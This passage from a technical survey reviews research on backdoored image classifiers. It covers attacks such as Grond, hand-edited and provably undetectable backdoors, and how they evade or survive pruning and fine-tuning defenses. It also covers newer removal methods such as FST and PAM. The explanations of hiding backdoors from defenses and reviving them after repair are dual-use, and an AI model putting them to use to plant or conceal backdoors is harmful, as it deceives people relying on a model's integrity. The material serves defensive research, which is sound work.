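The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ANP is adversarial neuron pruning and CLP is channel Lipschitzness pruning.

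| Poisoning rate | No defense | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.4 / 98.0 | 93.1 / 99.7 | 91.4 / 94.0 | 93.3 / 87.9 | 91.8 / 85.2 |
| 1% | 94.3 / 93.5 | 93.3 / 96.3 | 92.9 / 91.5 | 94.3 / 87.6 | 92.1 / 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 94.4 / 92.9 | 93.3 / 91.0 | 93.9 / 84.0 | 94.5 / 86.8 | 92.0 / 84.6 |

The attack success rate never fell below 84%, even with only 250 poisoned images, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 points. The defenses failed because they pruned parts of the network that mattered little to either task, not because removing the backdoor reduced accuracy too much. When Xu, Liu and colleagues compared weights before and after CLP, they found that it had changed a few backdoor-related neurons in a BadNets model but none in the Grond model.

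CLP's failure is the least surprising of the four. Grond identifies prominent channels with the same Lipschitz bound that CLP uses, so the attacker has in effect trained the network to pass CLP's test. The results for ANP and RNP are more informative because those methods look for different signs of a backdoor.

Another experiment suggests why ANP has trouble. ANP relies on backdoored networks making more errors than clean ones when their weights are disturbed. The researchers added noise to the normalization layers of a clean network and a Grond network. At a noise level of 0.4, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 85.7% in the clean network and from 94.2% to 88.3% in the Grond network. The backdoored network was, if anything, less sensitive, and its ASR stayed above 96% at every noise level tested. ANP searches for the most harmful disturbance, so this isn't quite the same test, but the extra sensitivity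 it relies on seems to be weak or missing in the Grond network.

### How much the suppression contributes

To separate the effect of the suppression from that of the trigger, Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the same trigger but no suppression. CLP then lowered the ASR from 98.6% to 4.0% and accuracy by 2.7 points. With suppression, the ASR after CLP was 87.9%, so the suppression clearly accounted for the backdoor's survival on this network.

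Suppression made almost no difference to CLP on InceptionNeXt, a more recent image network. The ASR after CLP was 96.6% without suppression and 96.9% with it, so CLP evidently can't find the backdoor in this network whether or not the attacker spreads it.

On ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, CLP lowered Grond's ASR only from 94.1% to 93.8%, even with a poisoning rate of just 0.25%. This is weak evidence that spreading a backdoor helps it survive pruning, because the test used a version of InceptionNeXt, and CLP also left six of eight earlier attacks with success rates above 60%. The test on German traffic signs is a better one, because it used a ResNet-18 and CLP lowered six of eight earlier attacks to below 20%. Grond's ASR was still 93.2%, down from 95.4%.

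The researchers also added the suppression to ten earlier attacks. The attacks' success rates after ANP pruning rose, most clearly for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. Because ANP doesn't use the Lipschitz bound, this increase is evidence that the suppression does more than hide channels from CLP.

WaNet, IAD and Bpp gained much less, which Xu, Liu and colleagues again attribute to how little these triggers change the image. This can't be the whole explanation, since Grond's trigger is faint too. Grond's trigger may need less amplification because it imitates features that the network already responds to. At the same strength, random noise produced an ASR of only 1.3%, compared with 98.0% for Grond's pattern.

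However, a backdoor can survive pruning without imitating features in this way. When the trigger was a small picture of a car pasted onto images mislabeled as airplanes, the attack success rate was 100% both before and after CLP.

Individual results can vary a lot. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' tests of Grond with wrong labels, CLP left an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 5%, 40.8% at 1% and 97.0% at 0.5%. Thin spreading does not explain the dip at 1%, which may reflect chance differences between training runs.

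They also tried to spread the backdoor through poisoned data alone. The strongest version had an ASR of 90.8%, but CLP lowered it to 5.8%. This was only one approach, and Narcissus shows that a data-only attack can survive CLP. Still, the result fits the idea that a supplier has much more influence over where a backdoor ends up than someone who can only add images.

### Pruning Grond with the trigger known

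All four defenses had to guess which neurons to cut, so their failure doesn't show that Grond's networks lack an acceptable mask. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore pruned Grond's networks by TAC as well, using the real trigger. This time, cutting the neurons that responded most to the trigger reduced clean accuracy. They conclude that a defender can't easily separate the backdoor neurons from benign ones without harming the ordinary task.

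This is among the best evidence that some backdoors have no acceptable pruning mask, because the same procedure worked on ten other attacks. Ordinary defenses fail on Grond because they miss the backdoor, but a better score for choosing what to prune might not be enough, since even pruning by a ranking based on the trigger damages the network.

It isn't proof, though. TAC measures how strongly a neuron reacts to the trigger, which corresponds roughly to $b_k$ in the arithmetic above. It doesn't measure $c_k$, the neuron's value to the ordinary task. Suppose one neuron has $b_k = 0.06$ and $c_k = 0.06$, and another has $b_k = 0.05$ and $c_k = 0.001$. Pruning by TAC would remove the first neuron before the second, although removing the second does far less harm to the ordinary task. Ranking neurons by $b_k/c_k$, or pruning single weights, might find a mask that TAC misses.

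TAC also doesn't measure how much of a neuron's reaction reaches the output. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying TAC by the channel Lipschitz bound to find channels that react to the trigger and influence later layers. They offer this product as a way to study attacks, but defenders couldn't use it because it requires the trigger.

Reconstructing the trigger could get around that problem, but Grond's trigger seems hard to reconstruct. Xu, Liu and colleagues tried five methods that search a model for a trigger, on 20 networks at each of three poisoning rates. No method flagged more than 5 of the 20 at any rate.

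### What thin spreading costs the attacker

Tajalli and colleagues, two of whom helped design Grond, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in images, internal features and weights. Grond generally had low TAC values and low Lipschitz bounds, which supports the original account. But its backdoor was much weaker on some datasets. With a ResNet-18, its ASR was 92.9% on CIFAR-10, 58.7% on CIFAR-100, 76.3% on Tiny ImageNet and 60.2% on Imagenette, a small set of higher-resolution photographs. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.4% to 5%.

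Part of this weakness may come from altering only images of the target class, which limits how much poison an attacker can add. But Narcissus has the same restriction and did better on all four datasets at the same poisoning rates. Suppressing prominent neurons may therefore weaken the attack somewhat, although the two attacks also use different triggers.

A backdoor can also look well hidden because the network hasn't learned it properly. On Imagenette with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Grond's attack success rate was 1.8%, so there was hardly any backdoor to find. Tajalli and colleagues advise researchers to treat such cases separately when judging how well an attack hides.

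They also found that no type of attack left small traces everywhere. Clean-label attacks, including Grond, left the smallest traces in the weights but made some of the largest changes to the images. A defender who can inspect incoming images may therefore have a better chance than one who has only the model, but this does not make pruning more effective.

### Backdoors written by hand

Before Grond, *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* showed that a supplier can evade removal by editing a trained network's weights directly. The edits create a path from the trigger to the supplier's chosen output through neurons that contribute little to the network's accuracy. In the convolutional networks tested, silencing any one of about 90% of the filters lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

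These backdoors use between 3% and 10% of the neurons in the fully connected layers, so they aren't especially thin. They escape notice because the edited weights stay within the layer's normal range, and because the attacker avoids filters with low activation on clean inputs, which fine-pruning would remove first.

Before any defense, attacks on the edited networks succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the networks had lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. The researchers then applied fine-pruning, allowing a five-point drop in accuracy, but the attacks still succeeded between 81% and 96% of the time.

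Hand-edited backdoors didn't always survive fine-pruning better than poisoned ones. On photographs of house numbers, their success rates after fine-pruning were 9 to 27 points higher. On CIFAR-10 they were 5 to 17 points lower, because the poisoned backdoors still succeeded 93% to 98% of the time. The experiment shows that edited backdoors can survive fine-pruning, but not that they survive because they were edited.

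It also tested only one pruning defense, which ranks filters by their activity. Pruning worked well against DFBA, another backdoor written directly into the weights, so a hand-edited backdoor is hard to prune only if the attacker hides it from the score the defender uses to choose what to prune.

The researchers believe that no defense can stop every such attack, because an attacker who knows the defense can adapt to it. They compare the problem to finding malicious code hidden in a compiled program, and note that checking properties of arbitrary neural networks is computationally hard. They concede that for any single backdoored network, there is some defense that detects the backdoor. They propose requiring suppliers to prove cryptographically that they trained the model as agreed.

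This argument is plausible but informal. Even if the general problem is hard, a particular backdoor may be easy to find, and a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without checking everything the network does.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography offers a more exact version of the claim. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, which Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, summarize. Let $g_i$ be the weights into hidden neuron $i$, and let $d$ be the number of inputs. In an honest network, these weights vary equally in all directions. In a backdoored one, they vary slightly more along one secret direction $v$:

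$$\text{honest: } g_i \sim \mathcal N(0, I_d), \qquad \text{backdoored: } g_i \sim \mathcal N(0, I_d + \theta v v^\top).$$

Here $\theta$ is the extra variance, and $v$ has length 1 and only a few nonzero entries. Moving an input along $v$ raises the network's activity enough to change its answer. This is an extreme case of thin spreading, because the backdoor is a slight pattern across all the neurons and no neuron needs to have unusual weights by itself.

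Anyone who knows $v$ can easily check for the backdoor by measuring whether the weights have a variance of $1$ or $1+\theta$ in that direction. Without $v$, they would have to search for it, and if $d$ is 512 and $v$ has 22 nonzero entries, there are more than $10^{38}$ ways to choose where those entries go.

The size of the search doesn't rule out a shortcut, so the proof needs an assumption. It assumes that sparse PCA detection, the task of noticing extra variance along an unknown direction with few nonzero entries, is too hard for any efficient algorithm when the signal is weak enough. Computer scientists have linked this to another problem widely believed to be hard, which is to detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a random graph. Under the assumption, every efficient test $G$ satisfies

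$$\big|\Pr[G = 1 \mid \text{honest}] - \Pr[G = 1 \mid \text{backdoored}]\big| \le \varepsilon(d),$$

where $\varepsilon(d)$ shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. It doesn't shrink fast enough to meet the usual standard in cryptography, as Eggen and colleagues note, and the theorem doesn't say how small it is for a network of a given size.

It is harder to prove that a backdoor in a trained network is undetectable, because nobody knows the distribution that weights trained without a backdoor follow. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a trained image classifier with random noise added to its weights as the baseline. The attack adds a hidden signal as well as the noise, and the paper proves that telling the two versions apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection. It also shows that the classifier with only noise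 added gives the same answers as the original, provided that the original's scores for the top classes aren't too close.

Eggen and colleagues object that this comparison is artificial, since networks with such noise don't arise from normal training. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a noisy classifier without a trigger is still clean, so a sound detector should not reject it. That definition is reasonable, but a cautious platform that could recognize the noise could still refuse every model containing it, even if that were unfair to suppliers. The proof doesn't rule out this defense.

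In experiments, the attack succeeded 99.5%, 93.5% and 99.6% of the time on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 1.5 to 8.5 points. These tests support the claim that current detectors fail, but the claim that all efficient detectors fail depends on the proof and its assumptions.

### What remains a conjecture

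Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison by strengthening a direction that a trained ResNet-18 or vision transformer already uses to separate two classes. Because this direction isn't random, a defender could estimate it, so the earlier theorem no longer applies. They conjecture that detection is still impractical because a planted direction would not stand out among the many strong directions already in trained weights. The conjecture covers only users who can't train a clean model for comparison.

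They also pruned their networks until clean accuracy had fallen by about five points. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, the attack success rate was still at least 89% in twelve and between 44% and 75% in the other four.

These figures overstate how well the backdoor survived, because the triggers often worked on clean networks too. One vision transformer classified cars with the trigger as trucks 91% of the time before the backdoor was planted and 95% afterwards. The rate was still 95% after pruning, but nearly all of it came from a weakness already in the clean network, which a pruning method designed to remove backdoors could not be expected to fix.

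Two results on blood-cell images show the effect of pruning more clearly. In one vision transformer, the trigger never worked on the clean network, worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one and still worked 75% of the time after pruning, so the backdoor survived. For another pair of cell types, the corresponding rates were 25%, 98% and 44%, so pruning removed about three-quarters of what the backdoor had added.

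### Undetectable doesn't mean unremovable

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable limits what pruning can do. If an efficient pruning method cut a recognizable set of neurons in backdoored networks but not in honest ones, a defender could detect the backdoor by checking which neurons were cut, which would contradict the proof. So no efficient pruning score can reliably identify such a backdoor, even if an acceptable pruning mask exists.

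The proof doesn't rule out destroying a backdoor without finding it, by applying the same treatment to every model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) shows that this is sometimes possible with a guarantee. The techniques draw on random self-reducibility, the ability to work out the answer to a question from the answers to other, random questions.

For example, suppose a model is meant to compute a function for which $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ always holds. To evaluate a suspicious input $x$, the user picks a random $r$, queries the model for $f(x+r)$ and $f(r)$, and subtracts. The model never receives $x$, so a trigger in $x$ has no special effect. With suitable arithmetic, each query looks completely random by itself. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the user's answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, whatever the attacker put in $x$.

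Goldwasser gives one method that removes all backdoors from a model and others that take less computation and remove them with high probability for particular inputs. None needs access to the weights. The method that repairs the whole model assumes that the correct labels are close to a function with a mathematical structure called Fourier-heavy. It is far from clear that recognizing objects in photographs has this structure, so the result doesn't yet give users of image networks a practical defense. It does show that a backdoor can be removable even if it is undetectable, and Choudhary and colleagues themselves recommend more work on defenses that don't depend on detection.

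## What retraining adds to pruning, and where it also fails

Unlike pruning, fine-tuning doesn't require the defender to pick out the weights that carry the backdoor. But clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalize the backdoor. The backdoor disappears only if the training happens to change the weights it depends on.

### Why the two methods complement each other

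Liu and colleagues explain the outcome by whether clean inputs activate the backdoor neurons. Let $a_j$ be an output of the previous layer, $w_{kj}$ the weight that carries it to neuron $k$, and $z_k$ the sum that neuron $k$ passes through the activation function $\phi$ to produce its own output $a_k$. Training changes $w_{kj}$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}\,\phi'(z_k)\,a_j.$$

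The slope $\phi'(z_k)$ is zero whenever $z_k$ is negative. If neuron $k$ is inactive on every clean image, the gradients for its incoming weights are always zero, so those weights stay the same. Its outgoing weights don't change either, because their gradients are proportional to $a_k$, which is also zero. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change a fully dormant backdoor neuron, while pruning by activity removes it early. Clean images do activate a shared neuron, so pruning by activity keeps it, but fine-tuning changes its weights.

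However, changing a neuron's weights doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. In the earlier three-neuron network, the margin is $-h_1 + h_2 + 3h_3$, and the shared backdoor raises $h_2$ to 3 on images of class A, for which $h_1$ is 2. Fine-tuning increases the magnitude of the weights on $h_1$ and $h_2$, because this makes the network more confident on clean images. If both weights double, the margin of a triggered image rises from +1 to +2 and the backdoor still works. Fine-tuning has a better chance in real networks, because the trigger and the clean content usually pass through many of the same weights, and adjusting those for clean images may disturb the backdoor.

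### Fine-pruning in 2018

Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with fine-pruning on their face, speech and traffic-sign networks. They tested both defenses against the ordinary attacks and the pruning-aware ones, which confine the backdoor to neurons that clean inputs also use. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in percent.

| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
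|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

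Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, and it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Against the ordinary attacks, most of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) came from pruning, which also lowered accuracy by about four points. Retraining then restored that accuracy and weakened the backdoors a little more.

The results only partly fit the dormant-neuron explanation. On traffic signs, fine-tuning worked much better against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one, as expected, but on speech it worked slightly worse. On faces, it completely removed the ordinary backdoor, even though the backdoor neurons were nearly inactive on clean images. Such neurons still receive small gradients, and changes in earlier layers can stop a trigger from reaching them.

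Fine-pruning's success against the pruning-aware speech attack is harder to explain. The attack still worked 52% of the time after fine-tuning alone, but never after fine-pruning. Yet Liu and colleagues say that pruning removes only decoys in this case, and decoys are dormant on triggered inputs too, so removing them should make no difference. Pruning may also have removed some active neurons, leaving larger errors for retraining to correct. Pruning may then help partly by forcing the network to relearn more, whether or not it removes backdoor neurons.

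Fine-pruning is also fast. Fine-tuning the speech network's architecture took less than an hour, while training it from scratch could take six days or more. But Liu and colleagues offer no guarantee that fine-pruning works. An attacker who supplies the model also chooses the weights where fine-tuning starts, and might find ones from which training on clean data leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would remove the backdoor, but fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch.

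Fine-pruning has done much worse against newer attacks. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it against their twelve earlier attacks, using clean images equal to 5% of the training data. It lowered the ASR to 5% or less for only four of them (WaNet, IAD, SSDT and DFBA). BadNets still worked on 71.7% of triggered images, and six other attacks worked on more than 93%.

### Why light poisoning can be harder to undo

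A backdoor can be harder to remove by fine-tuning when less of the training data is poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested four attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. They fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer, which turns internal features into a score for each class.

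When attackers had poisoned at least 10% of the data, retraining only the last layer lowered the attack success rate below 5% for every attack and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, both kinds of retraining failed against BadNets, Blended and SSBA (whose trigger differs from image to image). Against the clean-label attack LC, they failed only at rates below 5%. The one apparent exception to these failures was SSBA at 0.5%, where the backdoor was already fairly weak.

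To look for a cause, Min and colleagues compressed the features that enter the last layer into two dimensions and plotted them. In a network with a Blended backdoor and a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a separate group from clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed. The last layer can assign different labels to separate groups, but if the groups are mixed, any change to that layer that moves triggered images out of the target class also moves clean ones.

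If that is the problem, a defender needs to change the features themselves. Min and colleagues tried to force this by replacing the last layer with random weights, then either retraining the whole network or freezing the new layer and retraining everything before it. The averages below cover four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| What the defender retrains | BadNets at 1% | Average |
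|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.5 / 100 | 94.7 / 89.9 |
| Last layer | 94.0 / 100 | 94.4 / 90.9 |
| Whole network | 92.1 / 99.8 | 92.6 / 74.4 |
| Whole network, starting from a random last layer | 93.4 / 16.7 | 93.6 / 52.6 |
| All layers before a frozen random last layer | 91.6 / 3.2 | 91.8 / 15.1 |

Freezing the random layer worked best because the earlier layers had to produce features that suited it. This lowered accuracy by about three points, and it wasn't reliable, since the LC attack at a 1% poisoning rate still succeeded 65.0% of the time.

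These experiments show that large changes to the features weaken backdoors. They show less clearly whether entanglement is why backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning, because drastic retraining might also destroy a backdoor whose features were not entangled.

Entangled features also don't mean that pruning must fail. The features entering the last layer show only the final representation of a triggered image, and separate neurons in earlier layers could produce it. In the same paper, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) cut the ASR of BadNets at 1% from 100% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. So this network had an acceptable mask, even though ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights, had left the ASR at 99.8%.

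### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues then designed Feature Shift Tuning (FST) to move the features without losing so much accuracy. Let $\theta$ be the weights that produce the features, $w$ the weights of the last layer, and $w^{\text{ori}}$ the last layer's weights in the backdoored model. The defender starts from a random $w$ and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\, w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, w)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\| = \|w^{\text{ori}}\|.$$

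The first term is the error on clean images. The second is the inner product of the new and old last layers, which is large when they point in similar directions, so minimizing it turns the new layer away from the old one. The earlier layers must then adapt their features. Fixing the length of $w$ makes the second term depend only on the angle between the two layers. Otherwise, training could reduce this term forever by making $w$ longer in the opposite direction.

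On CIFAR-10, FST needed ten passes over 1,000 clean images. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with rates of 5% or lower, it reduced the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. The highest remaining ASR was 3.1%. FST also removed a version of Adap-Blend, an attack designed to entangle triggered and clean features.

Other researchers haven't reproduced such consistent results. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for Blend and 99.99% for AdvDoor after FST. Min and colleagues had reported 3.1% for Blend at the same poisoning rate of 5%. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave the defender half as many clean images, but Min and colleagues report that FST works with as few as 50.

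Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) also got worse results in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, with an average ASR of 39.9% over six attacks. In their tests, the method failed completely against BadNets and left Blend with an ASR of 36.2%. Since the two groups found that different attacks survive, the result probably depends more on details of the attack or the settings than on a fixed weakness to certain triggers.

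### Five kinds of fine-tuning against the same attacks

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared FST and ordinary fine-tuning with three other methods. FT-SAM trains the model to keep its error low under small changes to its weights, which tends to reduce unusually large weights. I-BAU looks for small changes to clean images that mislead the model and trains it to resist them. BTI-DBF(U) reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The table gives the ASR after each defense, in percent, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, except where stated.

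| Attack | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST | BTI-DBF(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 44.0 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Blend | 99.6 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| IAD | 2.2 | 2.9 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| AdvDoor | 68.7 | 1.2 | 17.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bpp | 3.4 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 26.8 | 2.7 |
| LC | 88.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| Narcissus | 92.9 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 98.1 |
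| Adap-Blend | 98.7 | 22.4 | 37.3 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| SSDT | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| DFST | 2.1 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 2.7 | 22.3 |
| DFBA | 10.1 | 5.2 | 100 | 57.6 | 100 |
| Grond | 94.3 | 80.1 | 93.9 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Grond, 1% poisoned | 85.5 | 79.2 | 91.3 | 96.6 | 88.7 |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoned | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.7 | 92.7 | 91.8 |

Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is generally more effective than pruning, but that depends on which method the defender uses. Excluding Grond, fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 5% or less in 26 of 60 combinations of method and attack (43%), while ANP, channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) and reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) did so in 19 of 36 (53%). FT-SAM was the exception among the fine-tuning methods. It succeeded against nine of the twelve attacks, while the best pruning methods each succeeded against seven.

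Pruning and retraining can each stop attacks that the other misses. Retraining with I-BAU or BTI-DBF(U) had no effect on the hand-written backdoor DFBA, but fine-pruning lowered its attack success rate (ASR) to 0.03%. The pasted picture of a car still worked as a trigger every time after pruning with CLP, but fine-tuning with FT-SAM lowered its ASR to 7.4%.

Grond survived both approaches. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its ASR averaged 93.4% across the five fine-tuning methods. The next most durable attack, Narcissus, averaged 64.2%.

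Grond suppresses prominent channels to resist pruning, but this also helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning. On the image network InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM lowered the ASR to 2.4% when the attacker used Grond's trigger without the suppression, but only to 92.0% with it. The trigger was the same in both cases, so its resemblance to the target class can't explain the difference. The reason is probably that FT-SAM works largely by correcting outlying weights, and Grond leaves few of them. FT-SAM changed the weights in a late layer less in a Grond model than in a BadNets model.

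### Backdoors that come back

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and three colleagues tested how much of a backdoor remains after a defense has brought the ASR close to zero. They briefly trained repaired models further on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten had the trigger and the attacker's label. They kept this number low so that a model that had never been poisoned would not learn the backdoor, and any model that did learn it must have retained something from its earlier poisoning.

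Each cell below gives the ASR, in percent, before and after this retraining. The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Pruned with ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| Retrained with FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
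| Retrained with FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| Retrained on the true trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |

The pruned models regained most of their backdoors, so ANP had disabled the behaviour without removing everything that supported it. For example, earlier layers might still have recognized the trigger and needed only a new connection to the target class. FST did no better, although two of its inventors led this study. The finding is convincing because the same few images taught a clean model almost nothing, as the control in the first row shows.

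Thorough removal is possible, as the last row shows. The models in that row had trained on images with the real trigger and correct labels, and they stayed close to the clean model afterwards. But this method requires knowing the trigger, and real defenders don't know it.

The threat is realistic if a user repairs a model and someone later fine-tunes it on data an attacker can access. The researchers also showed that an attacker may not need to change the weights at all. Faint additional changes to triggered images restored the backdoors of repaired models, raising the ASR by an average of 66 points, but had little effect on clean models.

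To explain why repairs were so fragile, the researchers mixed the weights of the backdoored model $W_0$ and the repaired model $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

At $t = 1$ this is the repaired model, and as $t$ falls it moves in a straight line towards the backdoored one. With the usual defenses, the ASR was above 20% when more than half of the weight came from the backdoored model. With training on the true trigger, the ASR stayed at or below about 2% until that share passed 80%. The researchers conclude that ordinary repairs stop too soon, at low-ASR solutions close to the backdoored model.

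Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), trains the model to behave correctly at a point some way back along this line. If $W$ is the current model and $W_d = W_0 - W$ is the direction back to the backdoored one, PAM minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_d}{\|W_d\|}\right)\right]$$

over clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. The number $\rho$ is the size of the step back. Because the stepped-back model must also resist the trigger, training pushes $W$ further away from $W_0$. A larger step gives more protection but costs accuracy.

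In the table's setting, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2%, which rose only to 4.6% after the retraining test. Clean accuracy was 92.7%, down from 94.6% before the defense. On Tiny ImageNet, retraining brought SSBA's ASR back up to 14.3%.

PAM relies on BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger. The reconstruction can be imperfect, since BTI-DBF's own repaired models regained their backdoors while PAM's mostly didn't, but it has to capture enough of the real trigger to guide training. In tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, retraining on BTI-DBF's reconstructions left attack success rates at 100% for Blend and AdvDoor and 99% for Grond, so PAM might not get a useful reconstruction against such attacks.

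### Newer ways to combine cutting and retraining

Retraining after pruning can restore lost accuracy, so a defender can prune more aggressively, provided that retraining doesn't also restore the backdoor.

In 2024, Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, built a defense around this trade-off. Like RNP, it first trains the network in reverse on clean images. The defender then measures how far the weights of each neuron $k$ moved:

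$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_i \big|\theta^{\text{unlearned}}_{k,i} - \theta^{\text{original}}_{k,i}\big|.$$

Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that changed most in this process also tended to change most when the researchers used triggered images to make the network unlearn the backdoor. Neuron weight change (NWC) therefore gives a defender without the trigger a clue to where the backdoor is. NWC's ranking of neurons overlapped more with the ranking by trigger-activated change (TAC) than the rankings from four older pruning methods did.

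The defender returns to the original network, takes the 15% of neurons with the highest scores, and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. Zeroing single weights preserved more accuracy than cutting whole neurons. For BadNets, cutting just enough to bring the ASR to nearly zero left accuracy at 80.9% with single weights and 69.5% with whole neurons. Both are well below the original 91.3%, so the pruning step alone would be unacceptable.

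Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss but also revived part of the backdoor. With Blended, it raised accuracy from 82.7% to 91.4% and the ASR from 0% to 6.4%. Lin and colleagues had noticed that neurons in backdoored models tend to have larger gradients than those in clean models, so they added a penalty on gradient size:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2.$$

With the penalty, the ASR after fine-tuning was 2.6% and accuracy was 91.6%. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned, the full method left an average ASR of 2.2%, compared with 54.7% for fine-pruning and 34.8% for fine-tuning alone. The method was less effective when 1% of the data was poisoned, possibly because the backdoor neurons changed less during unlearning.

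When Iwahana and colleagues ran the method with the same poisoning rate and share of clean data, the average ASR was 47.4%. On BadNets, the model ended up with an accuracy of only 29.2% and an ASR of 91.4%, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 90.7% and 1.3%. The two groups used slightly different versions of ResNet-18, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. The low accuracy suggests that the settings didn't suit the new network and the retraining went wrong.

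Iwahana and colleagues' own defense estimates what the trigger does to the features just before the last layer, without reconstructing the trigger itself. Let $\hat x_i$ be the features of clean image $i$, and $w_j$ the last layer's weights for class $j$. For each class $k$, the defender finds the smallest single shift $s$ that would move every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s}\; \tfrac12\|s\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat x_i + s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k.$$

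A backdoor makes it easy to reach the attacker's target class, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, it was between 2.4 and 2.9 standard deviations shorter than average, compared with 1.5 for the shortest shift in a clean model. The shift for the target class also resembled the true TAC values. The defender then fine-tunes the network to label each clean image correctly both with and without the shift. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this trains the network directly against the backdoor.

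This lowered the average ASR to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, with accuracy falling from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures there, but on German traffic signs it left an average ASR of 34.1%, compared with 2.4% for the new method. Iwahana and colleagues also tried using the estimated shift to choose neurons for pruning, but found fine-tuning more effective, even though both approaches used the same information about the trigger's effect.

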